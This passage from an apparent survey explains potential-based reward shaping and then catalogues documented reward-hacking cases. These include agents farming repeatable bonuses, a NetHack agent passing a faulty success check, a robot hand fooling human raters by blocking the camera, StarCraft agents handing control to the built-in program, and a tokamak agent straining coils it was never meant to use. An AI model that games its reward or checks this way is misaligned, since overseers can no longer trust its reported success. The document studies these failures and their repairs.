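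Capping an added reward can limit its effect. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, evolved a team of simulated soccer players and scored every game on a ranked list of achievements, from getting near the ball and kicking it to scoring goals and winning. Each item counted for more than all the lower ones combined. Kicking could change a player's score by at most 0.01, while a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. At the 1998 RoboCup tournament, the team won one game, drew one and lost one. Evolution can probably use such small differences because selection depends only on which of two teams scores higher. In reinforcement learning, a bonus that small may be too weak to guide learning.

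### Back and forth in a corridor

Whether a bonus makes an agent learn the wrong behavior also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the work of Ng and colleagues with a corridor of four squares and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right within the corridor. A step to the right then gives 2 and a step to the left still gives −1, so stepping right and then back gives a total of 1.

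Without discounting, an agent that walks straight from the left-hand square to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, and then the task is over. An agent that shuttles between two squares overtakes it after 107 round trips and can go on forever. With discounting, shuttling from the left-hand square is worth

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Walking to the goal | Shuttling forever |
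|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 106 | 501 |
| 1 | 106 | no limit |

The same bonus is harmless to a short-sighted agent but stops a far-sighted one from reaching the goal, with the change occurring at a discount factor of about 0.995. This is a problem because designers usually add a bonus when rewards are sparse, and sparse rewards also call for a discount factor close to 1, as Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. A designer might test a bonus at 0.99, see the agent reach the goal, then raise the discount factor for a longer task and find that the agent never reaches it.

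A bonus of 1.5 would be safe in this corridor, but only because each step carries a penalty of 1, so a round trip would lose 0.5 overall. Without that penalty, any bonus for moving right would let the agent gain reward by shuttling back and forth.

### Taking the bonus back

The designer can close the loophole by charging for a step left exactly what a step right earned. *Potential-based shaping* does this for every possible route at once. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′:

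F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives the four squares of the corridor potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the goal has a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the rewards are as follows:

| Move | Original reward | With +3 for each step right | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Into the goal | +100 | +100 | +91 |

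The agent still gets an immediate reward of 2 for stepping right, but a round trip gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally. Walking from the left-hand square to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as the original total.

The γ in the formula makes the amount added for entering a square cancel the amount subtracted for leaving it, even when later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, stepping from the first square to the second adds 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. Stepping back adds −3, which counts as −2.97 because it comes one step later.

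The term "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the start and the finish, not on the path, and a walk that returns to its start involves no net climb. If the bicycle's potential were minus its distance from the goal, the agent would lose as much added reward riding away from the goal on each lap as it gained riding toward it.

### Why the best policy stays the same

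There are two short proofs that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. One adds up the shaping rewards along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over three steps, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the first term shrinks to zero on an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

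The other proof looks at one step at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If R is the reward for the step, then

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

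The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward. The equation therefore has the same form as the original, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. With discounting, such an equation has only one solution, so the action values in the shaped problem are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, which leaves the best action unchanged. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

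The second proof also suggests setting the potential Φ(s) to the optimal value of s. The best action in every state then has an expected shaped reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The can-collecting robot's optimal values were about 13.8 with a high battery and 12.4 with a low one. With these as potentials, its expected shaped reward when the battery is low is 0 for recharging, −0.2 for waiting and −1.1 for searching, so even a robot that maximized only its next expected reward would recharge.

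A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate. Ng and colleagues tried a grid on which an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. On another grid, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before reaching the goal, and each flag raised the potential. If the whole route takes about 50 steps, their formula raises the potential by 10 for each flag. A designer can therefore reward subgoals in this way without changing the best policy, which addresses Sutton and Barto's main worry about such rewards.

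### Why other bonuses are not safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward depends on the state, the action and the next state but cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any function Φ, then there are transition probabilities and a base reward for which adding it leads to a policy that is not optimal for the base reward.

Two routes of equal length between the same two rooms, one through the kitchen and one through the hall, show why. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both, because that total depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps. Suppose another bonus adds 5 to the kitchen route and 3 to the hall route. If the base reward favours the hall by 1, the agent will now go through the kitchen. Jenner and colleagues call a pair of two-step routes like this a diamond. They prove that if any two steps out of the same state can be extended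 to form a diamond, a bonus that adds the same total to both sides of every diamond must be potential-based.

Despite the converse, other bonuses can be harmless in some environments. The bonus of 1.5 was harmless in the corridor, and so was the one-off reward for a door that every route to the exit must pass through. Which bonuses a designer can safely use depends on how much they know about the environment. The original theorem assumes that they know nothing about it, so for all they know, the agent could jump from any state to any other.

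Jenner and colleagues strengthened the result by allowing for a designer with partial knowledge, who may know that the environment is a grid but not where the walls are or how often a move fails. Potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is sure to preserve the best policies, provided that whenever a state might lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to them. This makes the converse much more relevant in practice, since few designers know so little that they have to allow for jumps from any state to any other.

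A designer who knows the environment's transition probabilities can change the reward in more ways without changing the optimal behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes these changes. One is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The can-collecting robot gets +2 or −3, with equal odds, for searching on a low battery, and its designer could replace both with −0.5. That value would be wrong in an office where the battery lasts longer, because the odds would be different. Other changes to the reward can also keep the same actions optimal, but the designer has to know which actions those are to verify this.

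### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping turns out to be equivalent to giving the agent different starting estimates, as Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved. His proof concerns Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what just happened:

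new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Anna and Ben each run a learner in the corridor, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. Anna's learner gets shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. Ben's gets only the original rewards but starts with every estimate equal to the potential of its square. Both learners step from the first square to the second and then back.

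| | Anna's program | Ben's program |
|---|---|---|
| Step right: error | (−1 + 3) + 0 − 0 = 2 | −1 + 3 − 0 = 2 |
| New estimate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Step left: error | (−1 − 3) + 0.2 − 0 = −3.8 | −1 + 0.2 − 3 = −3.8 |
| New estimate | −0.38 | 2.62 |

The errors are identical at each step. In the second square, Ben's estimate for every action is always 3 higher than Anna's, so both programs rate stepping left 0.38 below stepping right. Wiewiora proved by induction that this continues as long as the two learners have the same experiences. If they choose actions based only on the differences between estimates, as nearly all common methods do, they also have the same chance of taking each action next.

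This equivalence helps explain the invariance theorem, since learning corrects a potential as it corrects any other initial guess. For problems small enough for a table of estimates, Wiewiora recommends setting the table's initial values instead of changing the reward. Shaping may still be useful when there are too many states to list.

Because of this equivalence, a bad potential can slow learning just as bad starting estimates can. Wiewiora warns that if the estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent lowers its estimate for any action that turns out worse than expected and then tries something else.

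### When an attempt ends

The cancellation in the first proof leaves γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the last state. On an endless task it vanishes, but most training consists of attempts that end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits:

| Exit | Reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
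| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of 0. It should take the second exit, but with shaping it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to drop the shaping reward from the last step. Grześ shows that this isn't enough, because the states just before the exits can have the same lopsided potentials. His solution is to set the potential to 0 in whichever state an attempt ends, so that the last step takes back everything the agent still owes. (Klassen's drawing of the corridor gives the goal a potential of 9. That does no harm there, because the corridor has only one exit.)

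The chess program from the previous section received 0.1 for each point of material it took, so its return was higher for losing with 30 points than for winning with 5. The designer could instead use the total of these rewards as a potential, with no discounting. If the potential drops to 0 when the game ends, the losing program gets 3.0 for its captures and the same 3.0 is subtracted at the end, so its return is −1 and the winning program's is +1. If the designer forgets to reset the potential, the returns are 2.0 and 1.5, the same as with the original bonus.

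An attempt can also end because time runs out. The last state then counts as an end state for that attempt, and its potential has to be 0, even if the agent passes through the same state in the middle of other attempts.

The same care is needed when several agents learn together. Other researchers had proved that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. Grześ points out that potentials left over at the end can create new equilibria. In one example, two players each get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. A leftover potential of 30 on the mismatched outcome would raise each player's reward there to 20, so they would do best by choosing differently.

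### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns, for instance by using the agent's own latest estimates. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this can be safe, provided that leaving a state takes back what the agent received for arriving. Jenner and colleagues derived the result again by analogy with physics. If a room's potential was 3 when the agent entered and has since fallen to 1, the agent must still lose 3 when it leaves. If it loses only 1, it keeps 2 from the visit and can again collect added reward just for entering and leaving.

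This bookkeeping is harder in modern training programs, many of which store past steps and reuse them later, so they can mix shaping rewards from different versions of the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the added reward changes during training, including novelty bonuses that fade and feedback from people. The classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how quickly a changing reward can adapt without destabilising the learner.

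Wiewiora's equivalence also no longer holds in its simple form when the potential changes during training, according to Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A changing potential can't be equivalent to a single set of starting estimates.

### Limited training time

The invariance theorem is about the best policy, which an agent may not find in the time available. Müller and Kudenko studied the start of Q-learning, when every estimate has the same value Q₀. Trying an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀.

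A step in the right direction can earn a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and no other reward, moving from a potential of 100 to 100.5 adds 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or about −0.5. If the initial value estimate Q₀ is 0 for every action, the first update makes this step look worse than actions the agent hasn't tried. Negative potentials can instead reward standing still. Staying at a potential of −100 earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. Later experience corrects both mistakes, but that can take a long time.

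Large potentials can also make reaching the goal look bad at first. If the potentials in the corridor were 0, 50, 100 and 150, the step into the goal would earn 100 − 150 = −50. Walking to the goal would still be the best policy, with the same total of 97, but after reaching it for the first time, an agent would lower its estimate of that last step's value.

In one experiment, Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal value of each state. When all the agent's value estimates started at −1 or at 1, it didn't settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because untried actions looked just as good as the correct ones. Changing the starting value by 0.01 solved this, because the first correct action in each state then immediately looked better than the others.

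They propose adding a constant to every potential except those of end states, to compensate for the starting estimates and any fixed reward per step. The constant can't change which policy is best, but it can affect whether the agent learns that policy. On the grid, with a reward of 1 for the goal and 0 otherwise, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting estimates.

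The correction also created a new problem when each step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, the formula lowers all potentials by 20, and a one-off reward of 20 at the end of an attempt cancels this. The agent also received that reward when it ran out of time after 250 steps. In some runs, it got stuck going back and forth into a square where an earlier attempt had timed out. Runs either succeeded very quickly or not at all.

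Müller and Kudenko then tested shaping on two classic control problems, using a neural network instead of a table. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole. When the constant raised the potentials or was zero, the agent learned faster and balanced longer than without shaping. When the constant lowered them, the agent failed almost completely. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley, and the potential was the car's speed. Only two of the constants led to reliable success, and the better of the two cancelled the penalty of 1 per step. Shaping was useful in both problems, but its usefulness depended on the constant, which is irrelevant according to the theorem.

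### Tests on robots and with neural networks

The first proof still holds when an agent uses a neural network, because it covers every policy, including all those the network can represent. But learning becomes harder to predict. Changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so a designer can't simply fill in starting values, and the two learners in Wiewiora's proof may no longer make the same updates.

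Jeon and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot with ten controlled leg joints. The basic reward was mainly for running and turning at the commanded speeds, with penalties for things like jerky movement. They added three common hints: keep the body upright, keep it at a height of 60 cm, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. They trained the robot ten times without the hints, ten times with direct rewards for following them, and ten times with the hints as potentials.

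All three versions learned to run about equally well, as measured by the basic reward. The version with potentials reached slightly higher returns slightly sooner, a difference that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of about 0.9, compared with about 2 for each of the other versions.

The potentials' main advantage was that they were easier to tune. The researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it. With direct rewards, a large weight made the robot follow the hint but run worse. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. With potentials, the weights mattered much less. The robot also followed the height hint less literally, running at an average height of 63.9 cm, compared with 59.6 cm under direct rewards.

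Without potentials, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, but with them it ran normally. In theory, both versions should have had the same best policy, or nearly the same, so the potentials affected which imperfect policy the training found, in this case for the better.

The benchmark departed from the theorem in one respect. Shaping with the proper discount made learning unstable, so Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula but kept it at 0.99 for the rest of the training. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same as proper shaping plus a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), here one hundredth of the potential, at each step. The agent therefore had a small incentive to stay in states with high potential. This is a modest drawback given the gain in stability, but it means that the benchmark didn't test the strict method.

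More recent results are mixed. *RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must obey a safety rule while they work, tested potentials based on the shortest path through a diagram of the rule. This shaping left the optimum unchanged but evidently made practical results worse. It slightly destabilised one learning method, which settled on a suboptimal policy, while another method collapsed into the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different form of shaping, based on cycles in the diagram, improved both methods.

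### When the original reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the designer's original reward, even if that reward is bad. Sutton and Barto's maze robot, which got +1 for escaping no matter how long it took, would still have no reason to hurry. If a Minecraft agent's base reward counts crafting tables that don't exist, exploiting that error is just as rewarding after a potential is added.

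Potentials can help somewhat with small errors in the reward. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of training agents to cope with a reward that may be slightly off. The newer method adds a step that fits a potential function. A plausible reason is that two rewards that differ only by a potential make the same behaviour optimal, so an agent needn't guard against the difference. Performance fell with both methods as the researchers perturbed the reward more strongly, but it generally fell less with the newer one. The extra step added about 10 to 30 minutes to training runs that otherwise took between 50 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes.

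## What have engineered rewards produced in games and robots?

The best-documented failures of engineered rewards come from video games and simulated robots, where researchers can easily compare the reward an agent earns with what they wanted the agent to do. Dharna and colleagues collected many of these cases, often from the people who ran the experiments. Some agents repeatedly collected the same kind of bonus, as the circling bicycle did. Others scored well on a poor measure of the goal, like the Minecraft agents with their phantom crafting tables, or exploited a flaw in the environment. Only some of these failures involved reward shaping.

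### Bonuses that agents can keep collecting

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that received this score as its reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

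On average, the agent scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the comparison is a poor measure of skill. But it shows how misleading the score was, because anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

OpenAI proposed three remedies but didn't report trying any of them. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race. It could learn from people's judgments of its attempts. It could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but if all those games penalized driving off the road only slightly, it might treat leaving the road as unimportant in other games too.

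A more direct fix would be to reward each target only once, but the state would then have to record which targets had already been hit. Changing the course might also have worked, since Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to go in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. The same reward could therefore have passed a test on another course.

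A similar problem arose in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which armies fight each other. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small battles from the game into a benchmark. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the other. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a loss. The default reward gives points for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning. In the settings that *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, a kill is worth 10 points and a win 200.

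Some enemies are Protoss, a race whose shields absorb damage before it reaches their health. The shields grow back if nobody attacks them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing Protoss enemies when they had the chance. Instead, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

If a shield absorbs 50 points of damage and the agents earn one point of reward per point of damage, shooting down a regrown shield four times earns them as much as winning the battle.

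*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour with a different learning algorithm. It appeared in a battle between three Stalkers, which can shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The Stalkers have to shoot, run away when the Zealots get close, and shoot again. After brief training, the agents won almost every time. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The instability may have arisen because an agent could, in principle, collect shield damage until just before time runs out and still win, but would lose if it waited slightly too long.

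The agents mastered the benchmark's other 13 battles, five of which also had Protoss enemies. The Stalkers could probably exploit their enemies' shields more easily because they could stay out of reach while the shields recovered. As in CoastRunners, the reward's safety depended on details of the environment that its designers were unlikely to check one by one.

Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for this exploit but don't describe it. Since the 2021 agents found the exploit in the released benchmark, the patch either came later or didn't cover this battle. Potential-based shaping would also remove the incentive. If the potential is the negative of the enemies' total remaining health and shields, the agents lose as much reward when a shield grows back as they gained by shooting it down.

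An agent can also keep collecting a bonus that it receives only once per discovery. In Pokémon Red, a player explores a large world, trains creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it gets any reward for defeating one. A developer named Whidden first rewarded his agent for novelty to encourage exploration. At every step, the program compared the current screen with a collection of shrunken screen images. If none was similar enough, the agent received a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

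Rewarding new screens worked well at first, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, which had animated water and flowers and people walking around. Each screen earned a reward only once, but the moving elements kept producing new combinations. For example, ten elements with four positions each can produce about a million different screens.

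Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. The problem was easy to fix because anyone watching could see what was attracting the agent. In other games, a higher threshold may mean that the agent gets no reward for finding a new place that looks much like an old one. Dharna and colleagues suggest giving the agent a description of what is on the screen, such as "flowers", instead of the pixels. They warn that the agent might then find a different source of endless novelty.

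### Scores that measure the wrong thing

The Pokémon bonus was also a poor measurement, because a new image isn't the same as a new place. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has a similar problem with its score. To win, a player has to go down through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Agents win too rarely to learn from wins alone, so researchers usually reward increases in the game's score, which depends on factors such as depth, kills, gold and knowledge of objects. These increases add up to the final score, so this reward trains the agent to finish with a high score, whether or not it wins.

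*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition whose organisers ranked programs by number of wins and broke ties by median score. No program came close to winning the game, so the median score decided the result. The best program had a median of 5,300. A player can win with as little as 12,200 points, although human players who win average 6.98 million.

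Among people, high scores and wins generally go together, but not always. Some expert players try to win with the lowest possible score. When the best entry in the competition played as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, it scored more than 30,000 points in one in 20 games. That is over twice the minimum score for a win, but the entry was nowhere near winning those games.

According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in this competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters instead of making progress. Hambro and colleagues also found that some programs stayed near the top of the dungeon, but describe this as intentional. The three best entries were written by hand, so their strategies came from their programmers. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) says that the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level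 8, then went deeper quickly. This could be sensible preparation for the dangers below as well as a way to score points.

The programmers had a reason to be cautious, because the competition assigned each game's starting character and the median used for ranking depended heavily on the weaker ones. Staying on the upper levels protected these characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also contributed to the large number that starved, because food runs out there. The competition is therefore good evidence that the score was a poor measure of progress, but weaker evidence that learning agents discovered this by themselves.

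*BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, replaced the score with a measure based on human games. It rates an agent by how often people who reached the same dungeon level or experience level went on to win, using the higher of the two figures. But researchers don't necessarily use this measure as the training reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports it but still uses the change in score as the reward.

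The newer measure might not be a good reward either. People who reach a deep level are usually strong enough to survive there, which is part of why they often win. An agent rewarded for depth could run down the stairs with a weak character, collect the reward and die.

Other games have scores with the same weakness. *TextQuests* (2025), which tests language models on Infocom's text adventures, found that the games' built-in scores often reflect progress poorly. For example, players can finish *Moonmist* or *Witness* without getting the maximum score. The designers wanted to reward exploration and cleverness, and had no reason to make the score measure how close a player was to the end.

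Even a reward for reaching a specific goal can depend on a bad measurement. In another NetHack task, an agent has to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues created a reward from a language model's estimates of progress to help the agent explore. The agent's measured success rate was 40%, which was unprecedented, but the researchers found that it never left the first level.

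Dharna and colleagues report that the agent succeeded by seeking out, killing and eating a monster called a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters on the screen keep changing appearance during a hallucination, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it counted this as a success. Earlier agents hadn't found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively. Checking the adjacent character's identity in the game's internal data, instead of its symbol on the screen, should close the loophole.

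### The robot that flipped the brick

Measurements can also go wrong in robotics, where a program has to infer from positions and distances whether a robot has done something. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. Their final reward had five parts:

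| Stage | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, depending on distance |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick held and approaching the second | 0.25 to 0.5, depending on distance |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The 3 cm rule was meant to detect whether the arm was holding the brick, since a brick on the table can't be that high. But the rule's reliability depends on which point on the brick the program measures. A point on the underside, for example, goes up when the brick turns over, even if the arm never lifts it. At one stage of designing the reward, the team used the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick to get the reward for grasping it.

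With rewards for reaching and grasping, the arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In another case, it held the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. Neither problem was caused by where the program measured the brick.

Holding on to the brick can be the better choice for an arm that isn't yet good at stacking. Suppose that 100 steps are left and that holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, for a total of 25. Stacking it immediately earns almost 100, but a failed attempt earns nothing more. Trying to stack is then worthwhile only if the arm succeeds more than about a quarter of the time. An arm that succeeds once in ten attempts earns more by holding on, so it gets little practice at stacking.

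Popov and colleagues eventually found a reward that worked. Their trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. When the team rewarded only the finished stack, the arm didn't learn the task. Adding a reward for grasping made it learn to grasp, though very slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the team also added the distance-based rewards.

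The team also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards. In each attempt, a previously trained program performed the task up to a random point and the learning arm took over from there, so the arm sometimes started very close to success. It could then learn from only the reward for stacking, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. Learning with the shaped reward from ordinary starting positions took up to ten million steps. However, this method requires a program or person that can already do the task.

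Basing rewards on people's judgement avoids some of these problems but creates others. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the one in which the hand seemed closer to succeeding, and their choices determined the reward. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Human feedback therefore works well for obvious failures, such as the boat in CoastRunners, which anyone could see wasn't racing, but it is less reliable when the failure looks like success.

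### Flaws in the environment

StarCraft II also provides the clearest evidence that agents can cheat without shaping. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that in the team's first experiments without shaped rewards, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units, and it was quite good at winning battles. Because the rewards were going up, the researchers had thought that the agents were learning to fight.

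The reward measured victory correctly, but it was the same whether the learning agents or the built-in program was in control, and the researchers wanted the agents themselves to win. They fixed this by changing what happened at the edge of the area so that the built-in program no longer took over.

Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the patch for the shield exploit, whereas Foerster places it in the first experiments. Foerster's order is more plausible because he was there. In either order, removing the points for damage would have stopped agents from exploiting shields but not from leaving the area.

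In a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment, a simple goal exposed many such flaws. One team of agents earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders. The playground originally had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running, using it to block the seekers' view. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

The agents then learned many of the strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways and climbing over walls with ramps. But they also found more flaws in the simulator. It let agents push themselves without touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" to the hiders' shelters. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall.

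Sometimes a rule of the environment prevents behavior that a designer might expect the reward to prevent. In a standard test, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward as fast as possible, and the attempt ends if its body drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while looking for many different ways of walking, which they sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. The humanoid found a way to move forward without its feet ever touching the ground: it immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips. The team had assumed this was impossible, but they wanted to see unusual movements, so the result was more a surprise than a failure. If the goal is to walk upright, though, a reward for speed is not enough on its own.

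The same can happen with real machines. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place for fusion research. In a project with the Swiss Plasma Center, published in 2022, an agent trained to control these coils kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which astonished the physicists, who had spent years developing their own controllers. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, the agent had used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine.

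The physicists knew not to use the coils this way, but nobody had built that into the reward or the limits on the agent's actions. They asked the researchers not to use the strategy again in case it broke the machine. The team removed the coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and the new agent controlled the plasma without the strain. Removing the coils was safer than adding a penalty for strain, which might also have worked but would have let the agent accept some damage to the machine in exchange for better control of the plasma.

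### Which failures came from shaping?

Only the StarCraft shields and the Lego brick are clear examples of shaping in the strict sense, with rewards for progress on top of a reward for the task itself:

| Case | Main cause | Shaping? |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Repeatable bonus | No, the game's own score |
| StarCraft: shields | Repeatable bonus | Yes, points for damage and kills were added to a reward for winning |
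| Pokémon | Repeatable bonus | Unclear, a novelty bonus that may have been the only reward |
| NetHack: score | Poor measurement | No, the game's own score |
| NetHack: Oracle | Poor measurement | Not the cause; the check for success was faulty |
| Lego brick | Poor measurement | Yes, rewards for reaching and grasping were added to one for stacking |
| Robot hand | Poor measurement | No, human judgement |
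| StarCraft: leaving the area | Flawed environment | No, only winning counted |
| Hide-and-seek | Flawed environment | No, a reward for hiding or finding |
| Tokamak | Flawed environment | Not the cause; the agent could use unsuitable coils |

DeepMind (2020) uses the term more loosely, describing the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This is understandable, because the targets lie along the route and hitting them looks like progress. But the agent received no separate reward for finishing the race. Potential-based shaping keeps whatever policy is best under the original reward. In StarCraft, that reward is for winning, so replacing the points for damage with a potential would restore the right goal. The same repair wouldn't work in CoastRunners unless somebody also added a reward for finishing.

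The three causes also overlap. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the StarCraft case as a flaw in the reward if the team had penalised agents for handing over control instead of changing the edge of the area. A failure generally depends on both the reward and the environment, and designers can often repair either. Changing the environment usually makes sense when an agent does something that should be impossible, like pushing a ramp through a wall. If the behaviour is also possible in the real task, like letting an enemy's shield recover, it is better to change the reward.

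These cases don't support giving up shaping altogether. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from wins and losses alone as "prohibitively hard" in most of the StarCraft battles, and the Lego arm learned nothing from the stacking reward alone. In both projects, shaped rewards caused failures but also produced agents that could do the task. Even without shaping, a designer has to look for flaws in the environment.

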